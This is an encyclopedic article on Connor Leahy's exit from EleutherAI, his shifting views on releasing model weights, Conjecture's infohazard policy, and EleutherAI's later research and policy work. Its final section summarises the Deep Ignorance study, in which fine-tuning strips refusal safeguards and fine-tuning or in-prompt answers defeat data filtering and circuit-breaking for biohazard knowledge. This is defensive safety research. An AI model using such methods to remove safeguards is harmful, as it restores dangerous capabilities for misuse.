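# Connor Leahy's departure from EleutherAI and his later stance toward it

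## How Leahy left and EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher who co-founded EleutherAI, a group that builds language models (neural networks trained to predict text) and gives them away, and later founded Conjecture, a London AI safety company. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from superintelligent AI. EleutherAI has become a nonprofit research institute under Stella Biderman, a mathematician and AI researcher who joined in its first summer. Leahy and the institute now disagree about how freely anyone should publish powerful models, but the parting was friendly, on the public evidence. Leahy formally resigned about a year and a half after the first serious talk of a company, and took a seat on the new institute's board.

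### The Discord group and its models

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a model's weights can run, study and alter it, but OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself and let only selected researchers use the model. According to EleutherAI's history page, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a server on the chat platform Discord that July for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 openly.

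In a jokey account of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) traced the project to a half-serious exchange on somebody else's Discord server. Leahy still had access to many TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, from an earlier attempt to reproduce GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. A few people wanted to see how far they could get with the chips, though they didn't expect to get very far. They first called their own server LibreAI, then picked a name from *eleutheria*, ancient Greek for liberty. Most of the early members were software engineers and hobbyists with no standing in academic machine learning, who worked on the project without pay.

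EleutherAI described safety research as a primary motive from the start. It argued that companies that sell AI have an incentive to play down its risks, so outside researchers need large models of their own to examine. Under Leahy, the group released one large dataset and three sets of models.

| Release | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training text) | 1 January 2021 | 825 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters |
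| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion parameters |

Before training a large model, the volunteers had to build their own dataset, the Pile, because OpenAI had not released the text used to train GPT-3 and had said little about it. They spent months collecting the text. The day after they published the paper describing the Pile, they announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. Under the deal, which involved no payment, CoreWeave would supply the graphics processors (GPUs) for a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, the group would prominently thank the company, try to produce a compressed version of the model that was easier to deploy, and publish the weights for anyone to use.

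EleutherAI's members saw the two GPT-Neo models as practice for something far bigger and left them in storage for months before putting them online. The attention the models received surprised the group. A small team around Ben Wang then built GPT-J, which performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size.

A worldwide GPU shortage then delayed the large model. When the CoreWeave cluster was ready, the group trained GPT-NeoX-20B on it and planned to release the model at the end of 2021. They postponed the release because the model kept improving, and stopped training in late January. Black announced the model to the server a week before the weights were released. EleutherAI wrote in its retrospective that it was the largest freely available language model at the time. It was still less than an eighth the size of GPT-3, so the group had not reached its founding goal.

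### A withdrawal in stages

In July 2021 Leahy wrote that EleutherAI had given him "purpose, companionship and hope", and a few months later he was in talks about a company.

According to Leahy, EleutherAI had trouble because volunteers do what they enjoy. He compared running it to herding very clever, very distractible cats. Tasks like fixing bugs or scraping data often didn't get done. The pandemic had hidden the problem for a while, since people stuck at home had little else to do. Once they had jobs and social lives again, few wanted to spend their evenings debugging. Leahy was trying to do research inside EleutherAI and found that it wasn't working.

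The idea of starting a company came up early in EleutherAI's life, but Leahy shelved it to concentrate on open-source work. It became concrete around September or October 2021, when Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, approached EleutherAI and offered help. Friedman donated money to keep the group going, and he and Leahy met for coffee in Germany. There Friedman asked whether Leahy had ever thought of starting a company and suggested he visit the San Francisco Bay Area. Leahy saw the trip as a chance to talk to charitable funders of AI safety work as well. Much of the company's funding came from venture capital, including Friedman's.

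Sources give different dates for Conjecture's founding. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous 2023 review of the company, puts it in late 2021, with a team of four. EleutherAI's retrospective dates the official launch to March 2022, with three founders (Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour, who came from the software industry) and five early employees. The two dates could both be right if a small team started work over the winter and launched officially in the spring. In that case, Black and Leahy were already building a company when GPT-NeoX-20B came out.

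The public announcement followed in April 2022. Conjecture would do alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, and would keep its results private unless it decided after a review to publish them. Leahy said that EleutherAI would carry on as before and in the open. He said that he and Black still helped with moderation, organisation and choosing projects, though they had less time than before. Leahy played down the change, saying that EleutherAI had always been something people did around their day jobs and that his had simply become more demanding. But he also said that training a still larger model for EleutherAI was no longer a priority for him or Black, who had been the technical lead on that work. This was a bigger step back than his tone suggested, because building a GPT-3-sized model was the reason the group existed.

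The following months did not quite match Leahy's assurance that progress wasn't slowing. EleutherAI later put April to July 2022 under the heading "Identity crisis" and admitted that members had sometimes wondered whether the group was over. Leahy and Black were not the only ones to leave. Gao, the third founder, went to OpenAI to work on alignment, and Wang went there to work on language models. Most of the people with experience in generating images from text went to Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Others worked on projects run by outside groups. Each departure made the next more likely because people wanted to be where the activity was.

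On 2 March 2023, in EleutherAI's post announcing its new institute, Leahy wrote that he was "officially stepping down as an organizer and leader", together with Black, and handing "full control and responsibility" to trusted friends. He would still be around for chat and advice. He had already been running another organisation for at least a year.

Leahy gave alignment as his reason for leaving. He said that AI was advancing rapidly, the problem was far from solved, and he was needed elsewhere. He wrote only warmly of EleutherAI and did not complain about its habit of publishing models, but this is weak evidence that he had no objections, because people rarely criticize an organization in a farewell note. The retrospective contains one hint of a second motive. Its jokes about why Leahy wanted a company include the point that an employer can require staff not to share infohazards, true information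 whose spread could do harm. Leahy had said in April 2022 that such information was hard to handle in a public community. Still, he complained at greatest length about the difficulty of getting dull work done.

### The institute and its backers

Biderman came to much the same view of the volunteer model. By EleutherAI's account, she concluded that the group was too chaotic and could not keep people while teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and asking them to work for free. She turned down offers from companies that build language models because she thought it would be wrong to stop working on open-source AI. Instead, she spent the summer of 2022 planning a nonprofit. She moved new research projects onto the Discord server to give people a reason to come back, and helped past and present contributors find funding to work on EleutherAI part-time. Stability AI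 provided critical support during these months.

Leahy and Biderman agreed that EleutherAI needed to pay people, but Leahy favored a for-profit company and Biderman chose a nonprofit. Leahy thought a company would find it easier to hire and to sustain itself in the long run. Shivanshu Purohit, the institute's chief engineer, told The NonProfit Times that a nonprofit was "more on brand" and that the new status let the institute take money from funders such as Hugging Face, which hosts and shares AI models. Biderman told the same outlet that the institute could now keep full-time staff and plan longer projects than volunteers could manage.

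EleutherAI's purpose also changed. Within a year of its release, GPT-NeoX-20B had gone from the largest publicly available model to joint sixth, and the largest was now as big as GPT-3. Other organisations were now doing what EleutherAI had set out to do, so its members felt free to turn to the research they had wanted the models for, above all alignment and interpretability, the study of how a model works inside.

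The March 2023 post said that more than twenty regular contributors were now working full-time on research. Three people would run the institute. According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, Biderman was executive director and led research, Curtis Huebner led alignment work, and Purohit led engineering. The article lists the funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, the design software company Canva and Nat Friedman, who had earlier backed EleutherAI and Conjecture. LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023) presented the move as an attempt to avoid the shortages of money and expertise that had often affected earlier open-source efforts.

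Money remained tight by the standards of the field. The institute had revenue of $1.96 million in 2023 and $2.81 million in 2024, according to tax data on Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofits' filings. Most of its income in those two years came from large donors, whose names are withheld from the public filing. By comparison, Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022.

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, saw these events differently. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* quotes him as saying in February 2023 that "Eleuther basically split into two." In his account, one part was Stability AI, with the people who worked on making AI more capable, and the other was Conjecture, with those who worked on alignment.

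EleutherAI's members scattered, and the group was then rebuilt around those who stayed, which is closer to what happened than Mostaque's account of a split into two. His account has some basis. He had been active on the EleutherAI server and, as the anonymous reviewers understood it, recruited much of Stability AI's first team there. They also reported that Stability AI had directly employed key EleutherAI staff, in an arrangement resembling one charity handling the payroll of another. Conjecture called the review a "hit piece" and said it contained inaccuracies, but did not answer it line by line. Mostaque's account leaves out Gao and Wang at OpenAI, the smaller groups that former members had founded, and EleutherAI itself. When he spoke, Biderman's revival of EleutherAI was already well under way, partly with Stability AI's money, and the institute went public within weeks.

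### Who sat on the board, and who leads now

Leahy kept one formal tie to EleutherAI, a seat on its board. In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that its board of directors would include him and Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of North Carolina. The NonProfit Times called it a "board of advisers", which would have been a weaker role, but the institute's own wording is more reliable. Mostaque, whose story had left EleutherAI out, also joined the board. The anonymous review of Conjecture, from later in 2023, describes both Leahy and Mostaque as members.

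The institute's 2024 tax return, as Siviq reproduces it, lists Biderman, Mostaque and Raffel as the three voting board members, and no longer includes Leahy. He must have left between the 2023 announcement and that return, but the exact date cannot be established. Neither the return nor the institute's own pages give a reason, and the lack of one is not evidence of a quarrel.

Biderman still leads the institute. EleutherAI's *Staff* page in December 2026 lists her as executive director and the only person under "Leadership". Huebner and Purohit no longer appear there, and the page does not list a board. The institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff and still faces the difficulty that drove away both founders and volunteers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that Biderman's employees see their pay triple or quadruple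 when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hire them away.

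## Leahy's rules for releasing models, 2021 to 2023

By the time Leahy left EleutherAI, he had been arguing in public for almost four years about which models people should publish, starting with one he had trained himself. He did not criticise open release when he left. At EleutherAI, he and his colleagues judged each release separately and were willing to publish models that lagged behind the frontier (the most capable models in existence, public or private). At Conjecture, everything stayed private unless a review cleared it. Leahy has said many times that his practice changed but his views did not change much. He is mostly right about 2021 to 2023, but his 2019 position is harder to reconcile with that claim.

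### The GPT-2 copy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it for spam, fake accounts and false news. Leahy, then a student, thought OpenAI was wrong. He trained a copy on free computing time from Google, which took about 200 hours of work and cost him €600 to €800. On 6 June Leahy (2019) published a long essay announcing that he would release the copy on 1 July, and asked readers to talk him out of it. A week later he announced that he wouldn't release it.

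Forum users reproduced and debated Leahy's reasons in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion named after his second post. Three people from OpenAI had spent an hour with him without convincing him, but Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, succeeded. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now thought that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then. He wrote that postponing a release for extra evaluation "should be the norm rather than the exception".

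He gave up little, because the copy was poor. In an *Addendum*, Leahy reported that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 43.79 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, against 18.67 for GPT-2. Its score was more than five times GPT-2's on another test and more than twelve times on a third. Leahy admitted that he had let training and test data mix, and that his published samples came from a version only halfway through training. He doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public.

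Six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, although several organisations had built the means to train one. Leahy released his copy that November, a week after OpenAI released the original. He had already published his training code and some smaller models in July. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* argues that releasing the code was hasty, because anyone with enough computing power could have used it to train a better model than Leahy's.

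### Case by case at EleutherAI

By 2021 Leahy was arguing for release. InfoQ (2021) reported that he answered worries about the misuse of GPT-J with *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a post on EleutherAI's blog.

His main argument was that safety researchers needed the weights to study how a model works inside, and that some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, only become noticeable in large models. Leahy thought the first AI to transform society might be a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design, so work on models like GPT-3 might carry over to it. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. He concluded that models of its size were not "world-endingly dangerous" and that researchers should study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

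In a 2022 interview on the Open Source Initiative's podcast (*Episode 3*), Leahy called this an arbitrage opportunity. Training a large model is very expensive, but experimenting on one costs orders of magnitude less. EleutherAI could pay the training cost once, and academics with small budgets could then do the research.

Leahy also thought that withholding the models would achieve very little. He attributed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 to the paper describing it, which had shown how simple the method was. He reasoned that if volunteers could follow it with donated computers, a government certainly could. He expected a tiny share of dangerous actors to do nearly all the harm, and he thought nobody could keep the technology from them. On propaganda, he compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that society had learned to live with doctored pictures without banning the software.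 He had made a milder version of the argument in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, where he said that convincing digital content was getting cheaper to produce whether or not EleutherAI released a model.

Leahy didn't derive the 99% figure from anything, but the idea behind it has some support. *Publication decisions for large language models*, an analysis of how much developers help each other by publishing, estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived about two months sooner and OPT-175B, Meta's model of GPT-3's size, about two weeks sooner. By these estimates, keeping the code secret barely slowed Meta, a well-staffed company.

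People who could never have trained a model gain the most from free weights, and they include spammers as well as academics. Leahy accepted that people might use the models for spam, or for something bad that he hadn't thought of, but judged that the benefits were larger.

Leahy's 2021 post also said that EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, if it somehow had one, because no one could know what it might do. This limit excluded almost no models at the time. In April 2022 he set a much stricter one, saying that EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art or was unprecedentedly large.

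GPT-NeoX-20B passes that test only if private models count, since it was the largest model that anyone could freely download. The GPT-3-sized model that EleutherAI never built would also have passed only on that condition, because it would have put the group level with OpenAI, not ahead.

A limit of this kind also rises over time. Whenever a company builds a stronger private model, the rule lets others publish a stronger open one, even if nobody has shown that releasing its weights is safe. Leahy's argument that GPT-3 had done no great harm does not show this either, because OpenAI controlled who could use GPT-3.

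Leahy's best example of restraint at EleutherAI involved an idea rather than a model. He said in 2022 that the group had found at least two ways to make models more capable before anyone else, and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. The group later published the idea. Leahy thought he had shown a draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who might be able to confirm the story. Without confirmation, it rests on Leahy's word, but it fits his claim that EleutherAI never meant to publish everything.

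### Private by default at Conjecture

Conjecture reversed the burden of proof, so that publishing research required a justification. Leahy reasoned that alignment research keeps producing ideas that make AI more capable, since a model that is better at doing what its user wants is usually also more capable. Someone trying to make a network easier to understand might find a trick that made it five times as efficient, and nobody could take the trick back after publishing it. He compared the rule to wearing a seatbelt and expected Conjecture to publish most of its work eventually, especially on interpretability. The company would also keep its models private, though it might make exceptions after consulting outside alignment researchers.

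Leahy thought EleutherAI had done an "astoundingly good job" of not pushing out everything it discovered, but a public, open-source community could keep only so much secret. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, illustrates the problem with 30 employees who each have a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets. The chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If each is 99% reliable, the chance is 74%, and at 90% it is only 4%. Conjecture concluded that it couldn't safely tell secrets to its whole staff, let alone to a Discord server that anyone could join.

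For each new project, the project's leader and an "infohazard coordinator" chose one of three levels. The coordinator was Leahy.

| Level | Who could know |
|---|---|
| Secret | Only people on a written list, which had to include the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation |
| Public | Anyone |

Under Conjecture's policy, any new technical idea that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret. Everyone on the project and Leahy had to agree before it could be moved to private. To publish it, the team had to agree unanimously and then get approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, for this role. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job. Staff could not reveal that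 Conjecture was using an already published technique to train networks faster, because this might draw attention to the technique. The policy allowed staff to share only public information in certain places, including EleutherAI's public Discord channels.

A commenter on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* worried that decisions that should take days might take months, because they would depend on unanimous teams and busy outsiders. The commenter also pointed out that if only Leahy knew every secret, he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

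The anonymous critics were more worried about power. Employees who didn't know what their colleagues were doing would struggle to tell whether the company was adding to the danger. Leahy, as chief executive, could also overturn the policy, as could a majority of the owners. The switch had a real drawback, because outsiders who could at least inspect what EleutherAI released had to trust Leahy's judgement about work at Conjecture that they would never see.

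### How much Leahy changed his mind

When forum readers asked about the contrast in April 2022, Leahy called the new rule "a bit of change" and said it was mostly about being more deliberate. Later that year he told the interviewer Michaël Trazzi that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", although he didn't think it was. Researchers in David Bau's lab had used GPT-J in work on editing facts stored in a model, and the safety group Redwood Research had used the GPT-Neo models. Leahy also said building the models had taught him much of what he needed for Conjecture. He strongly disagreed with other open-source groups, some of them offshoots of EleutherAI, that wanted to publish everything.

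In a later comment, when he was no longer in charge of EleutherAI, Leahy wrote that Conjecture was "not a deep shift in my beliefs about open sourcing". He said EleutherAI had always released specific things for specific reasons, and had delayed or withheld some discoveries. He strongly expected the group to keep avoiding releases that pushed the frontier.

In their June 2023 review, the anonymous critics found Leahy's record less consistent. He had planned to release his GPT-2 copy, decided against it and then released it after all. In 2021 he argued for releasing large models, and in 2022 he adopted one of the most restrictive policies at any AI company. The critics concluded that nobody should count on his latest position to last. Conjecture replied that the critics had presented a nuanced question about small open models as "rash behavior" while admitting that they found Leahy's arguments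 plausible. It also stressed that the models predated Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind work that showed developers how to get much more out of the same computing power.

Leahy's statements from 2021 onwards are fairly consistent. EleutherAI's rule was mostly about models, while Conjecture's was mostly about methods. A person can want to publish a model that is weaker than what companies already have and also want to hide a new method for building stronger ones.

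Leahy's position changed more between 2019 and 2021. In 2019 he wanted researchers to treat delay as normal, but two years later, in his post for EleutherAI, he dismissed it as no solution to the misuse of language models. He had never really accepted that GPT-2 was dangerous, so his opinion of the models themselves may not have changed much. But he had held his copy back for the sake of a norm, and by 2021 he no longer seemed to think the norm worth observing for models of this kind. The critics suggested that EleutherAI could have given vetted researchers early access before releasing a model to everyone. This would have been a small burden on the group, and it is close to what Leahy had asked for in 2019.

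He changed his mind more clearly about whether anyone could stop AI development. In the Open Source Initiative interview, he called telling people not to do AI "hopeless", saying that people can't coordinate on such things and that there is too much money in it. A year later, in its reply to the critics, Conjecture urged anyone worried about a race to push for a ban on superintelligence. That is much narrower than a ban on AI, but it would still take the sort of coordination Leahy had said people couldn't manage.

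### Whether EleutherAI sped up the race

The critics also argued that EleutherAI had "mostly failed at its goals of AI safety" and had done harm by speeding up AI development, mainly by helping to create Stability AI. They saw little meaningful alignment research from the group in Leahy's time. They thought its backers cared more about getting strong models than about safety, citing CoreWeave, which used EleutherAI's models to sell a text-generation service called GooseAI. Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control. The critics acknowledged that GPT-J had enabled some valuable safety research.

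Conjecture answered that its critics were blaming the wrong target. It argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because the market or their investors demanded it. This may be true, but the reply never mentions the charge about Stability AI. The critics made much the same point, saying that their worries about other labs did not erase their worries about Conjecture.

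Leahy had given Trazzi a better defence the year before. He said people at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood the importance of GPT-3 straight away, so EleutherAI had not alerted them to anything. He also said EleutherAI had made alignment respectable among ordinary machine-learning researchers. Of five core members who changed jobs because of the group, four had gone into alignment.

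Trazzi then tried to quantify EleutherAI's effects. He had talked to Leahy for three hours and to one of GPT-J's developers for several more, and he said these conversations helped him understand their reasoning better. He set the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper at −1 and used it as his unit. For each effect of EleutherAI, he gave a range that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

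| Effect of EleutherAI | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Making researchers more interested in scaling up models | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Possible harm from future open models built on its infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment | 0.25 | 1 |
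| Making alignment researchers more interested in work on current kinds of AI | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Creating a space where alignment had high status | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Sum** | **−1** | **3.275** |

Trazzi gave the sum as an 80% range for the total and called EleutherAI "plausibly net good", while admitting that probability doesn't work this way. The low end of the sum assumes that all eight effects turn out badly together, which is much less likely than any one of them doing so. The sum would be a true 80% range only if the effects were perfectly correlated.

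If the eight effects were independent, good and bad surprises would partly cancel. Treating each range as a bell curve, the half-width for the total would be the square root of the sum of the eight squared half-widths, or about 0.84. The midpoints add up to 1.14, so the 80% range for the total would run from about 0.3 to 2.0. Some of the effects surely share causes, so the correct range on Trazzi's guesses lies between this range and the one from his shortcut. His shortcut therefore made the case for EleutherAI look less certain than his guesses implied.

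The guesses are the bigger problem. The midpoints of the last four rows add up to 2.1 and those of the first four to −0.96, so the favourable result depends on benefits that are very hard to measure. These benefits also overlap, since a professor who took up alignment after spending time on the server could count towards both the fifth row and the eighth. If the four benefits were half as large, the midpoint of the total would be only 0.09.

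The widest range is for harm from future open models, which Trazzi could only guess at in 2022. He also left out Stability AI, and an additional harm slightly larger than the GPT-3 paper's would cancel the surplus.

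## What EleutherAI has released and argued since

With other organisations now publishing large models, EleutherAI turned from building bigger models to studying them. In *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, its members wrote that most of their recent effort had arguably gone into interpretability. They thought it suited them because ordinary machine-learning researchers could take it up easily and EleutherAI was well placed to support work on larger models.

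Biderman's staff at EleutherAI trained several models from scratch for a study published in August 2025, and the institute still lists building models for scientific work, such as mathematical reasoning, among its activities. Wikipedia's statement that EleutherAI no longer trains its own models is therefore wrong, unless it refers only to record-breaking ones.

### Pythia

The new institute's first big release was *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, all smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. The researchers trained eight sizes of model on the Pile and the same eight sizes on a copy without near-duplicates. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and within each set of eight the text came in exactly the same order.

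The team also kept 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of its weights at different points in training. The other public model families they compared had at most 30 for every model. With the checkpoints and the data order, a researcher can return to a chosen point, see what data the model had been trained on by then, and change what it is trained on next.

Biderman and colleagues tried this on gender bias. They restarted four of the models with 7% of their training left and swapped the masculine pronouns in the remaining text for feminine ones. On a standard test, all four then made fewer stereotyped links between jobs and genders, and the largest made more links that went against the stereotype than with it. The models became only marginally worse at predicting text. Because the team had changed only the pronouns, they could be fairly sure that the swap had caused the difference.

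Another experiment found that models memorised text at about the same rate whether it appeared early or late in training. Several of the authors had expected them to memorise later text better. The test gave the models 32 tokens from the training data and counted a passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 correctly. The result means that a developer can't stop a model from reciting private text by moving that text to the beginning or end of training. The authors suggested putting it at the beginning anyway, so that the developer has a chance to notice the problem before training finishes.

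About 45% of the way through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about things that the training text mentioned more often, but smaller models mostly didn't. The Pythia models' overall performance was unremarkable, about the same as that of Meta's OPT models of the same size.

### The Common Pile

Experiments like these need public training data, but the Pile was hard to keep public because it contained copyrighted text and drew takedown notices under US copyright law. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether anyone could train a good model without such text. The authors included Biderman, several other EleutherAI researchers and Colin Raffel, who sits on the institute's board.

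They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books, patents and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They accepted only text in the public domain or under licences that let anybody use, change and share it for any purpose, which ruled out "non-commercial" licences. They also dropped several large collections because they couldn't trust the licence labels. People often repost others' work under licences they had no right to grant.

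The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The first beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at academic knowledge and coding. It lagged on everyday common sense, perhaps because openly licensed text includes few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. The second was competitive with Meta's Llama 2, although the team had run through the same data again, repeating some sources up to 16 times.

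The rival models dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, outperformed Comma on most tests. Comma is good evidence that a developer with a fixed training budget loses little by using only openly licensed text. It is much weaker evidence that there is enough of this text for the budgets companies now have, since the team was already repeating data heavily at two trillion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues also acknowledged that an author who chose an open licence may never have thought about AI training.

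### How safety funders saw the group

Under Leahy, EleutherAI had trouble convincing AI safety funders that its work counted as AI safety. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue, a participant who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund recalled that Leahy had applied for money for EleutherAI. The fund, which makes grants to reduce large-scale risks to humanity, declined because the group seemed to be doing mostly capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. It told Leahy it would be interested in paying some of the same people to work on alignment.

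Later Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder of AI safety research, recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years (Biderman has said three). The money was for Nora Belrose, the institute's head of interpretability, to do research and hire assistants. Biderman described the process as pleasant and very easy. They spent about half an hour explaining what the institute studied and another half hour on what it wanted to do next, and some people at Open Philanthropy were surprised by how much their interests overlapped with the institute's.

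The two funders were separate, so neither reversed a decision. They seem to have applied much the same standard, since the fund had been open to paying for alignment research from the start. EleutherAI had changed more than the funders had, and by the second decision it had a body of interpretability work to show. The grant was for that work, so it is weak evidence of whether Open Philanthropy approved of publishing models.

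### Biderman's case for openness

In late 2023, Biderman put EleutherAI's case to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings with outside experts, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. She argued that society should not rely on AI systems that only their makers, or auditors the makers choose, can inspect. Anyone can search EleutherAI's training data to check whether it includes their writing, or whether a model's output is invented or repeated from the data. Outsiders can't do this with closed models, and she said companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the limits of their systems.

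Biderman's main example of the harm done by secrecy was Minerva, a mathematics model that Google developed in 2022 and kept private. Mathematicians couldn't use it, and the academics who had helped build another model on top of it lost access when their project ended. When Biderman told a workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics thanked her afterwards. She asked the senators for more public computing power and, above all, for clarity about copyright, because organisations that wanted to be open about their training data feared the legal consequences.

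EleutherAI also objects to the concentration of power. It calls the technology highly promising and potentially dangerous, and rejects the idea that employees of a few for-profit companies should decide its future.

Biderman told the senators that closed models are not safe either, since their safety filters do more to make them look safe than to protect anyone. This is a good reason to distrust the companies' assurances, but it doesn't show that publishing weights is safer. A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, repair a filter and cut off a user. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies people download. Many of her examples also concern researchers, and a company could give them access without letting everyone download the model.

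In online discussions, she has said she hopes the US government will use "coercive force" to make companies give outsiders early access for testing, as well as access to training data and base models, which are models that a company has not yet trained to behave like assistants. She argued that without such access, nobody outside OpenAI could properly test theories about why its models behaved as they did.

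She was much less keen on rules for people who work with open models. Discussing a licensing proposal from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, she said it would be "absurd and harmful" to make everyone who fine-tunes Llama 2 get a licence. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new text, and hobbyists do it routinely. She thought that nobody could enforce such a rule, and that large companies would break it and pay the fines while small developers stopped work to wait for permission. She allowed that fines big enough to wipe out the profits might change the companies' behaviour. She also doubted that US law let the government regulate models that their makers never released.

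The institute had a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 did not distinguish between OpenAI, a nonprofit and a hobbyist. According to EleutherAI, Pythia's checkpoints and variants would have counted as more than 5,000 separate models, each requiring its own documentation and testing. (Sixteen models with 154 checkpoints each make 2,464, so the higher figure presumably includes versions not described in the paper.) The draft also required energy data for computers that EleutherAI did not own, and the cloud companies treated some of that data as secret.

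That July, EleutherAI published a joint position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, the German nonprofit LAION and the think tank Open Future. The groups asked lawmakers to make clear that collaborating on open components and posting them in public repositories does not by itself subject people to the Act's requirements. They also asked lawmakers to allow limited testing in real-world conditions and to set requirements for large general-purpose models that took account of how people develop and use them. They accepted that openness was not enough by itself and that AI needed standards, oversight and clear liability. EleutherAI promised to comply with the final law as best it could and to publish what compliance cost.

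One expert told Tech Monitor that open source was incompatible with deploying AI safely, because there was no easy way to take responsibility for misuse. The joint paper proposed checking systems when someone puts them into service or on the market. This could work for a company that sells a product built on an open model, but it offers little protection against someone who privately downloads the weights to do harm.

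### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can switch off a private model if it discovers that the model is helping people make weapons, but it can't switch off weights that people have already downloaded. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opened with this objection to releasing weights, quoting an international report on AI safety. Built-in safeguards had not solved the problem, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing. Fine-tuning could consistently undo the existing safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

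*Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes an attempt to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place. Biderman came up with the idea. In a companion post, also called *Deep Ignorance*, the institute gave the example that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help, even if it never refuses a question about bombs.

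The researchers measured knowledge with a public biology test whose questions are harmless but cover knowledge a bioweapon maker would also need. A language model listed about 6,000 telltale terms, and the team flagged every document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. For the main part of training, the researchers skipped this second check and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with filtering and one without.

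The filtered models did no better than chance on the hardest version of the test, and their general knowledge showed no clear damage. The team then attacked these models by fine-tuning them on the papers the test questions came from, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Their scores rose but stayed below those of the model trained on unfiltered data. The table compares filtering with circuit-breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics.

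| Attack | Filtering | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the biology papers | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Failed quickly |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Resisted | Failed quickly |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning and putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

Using both defences together did not stop the last attack either.

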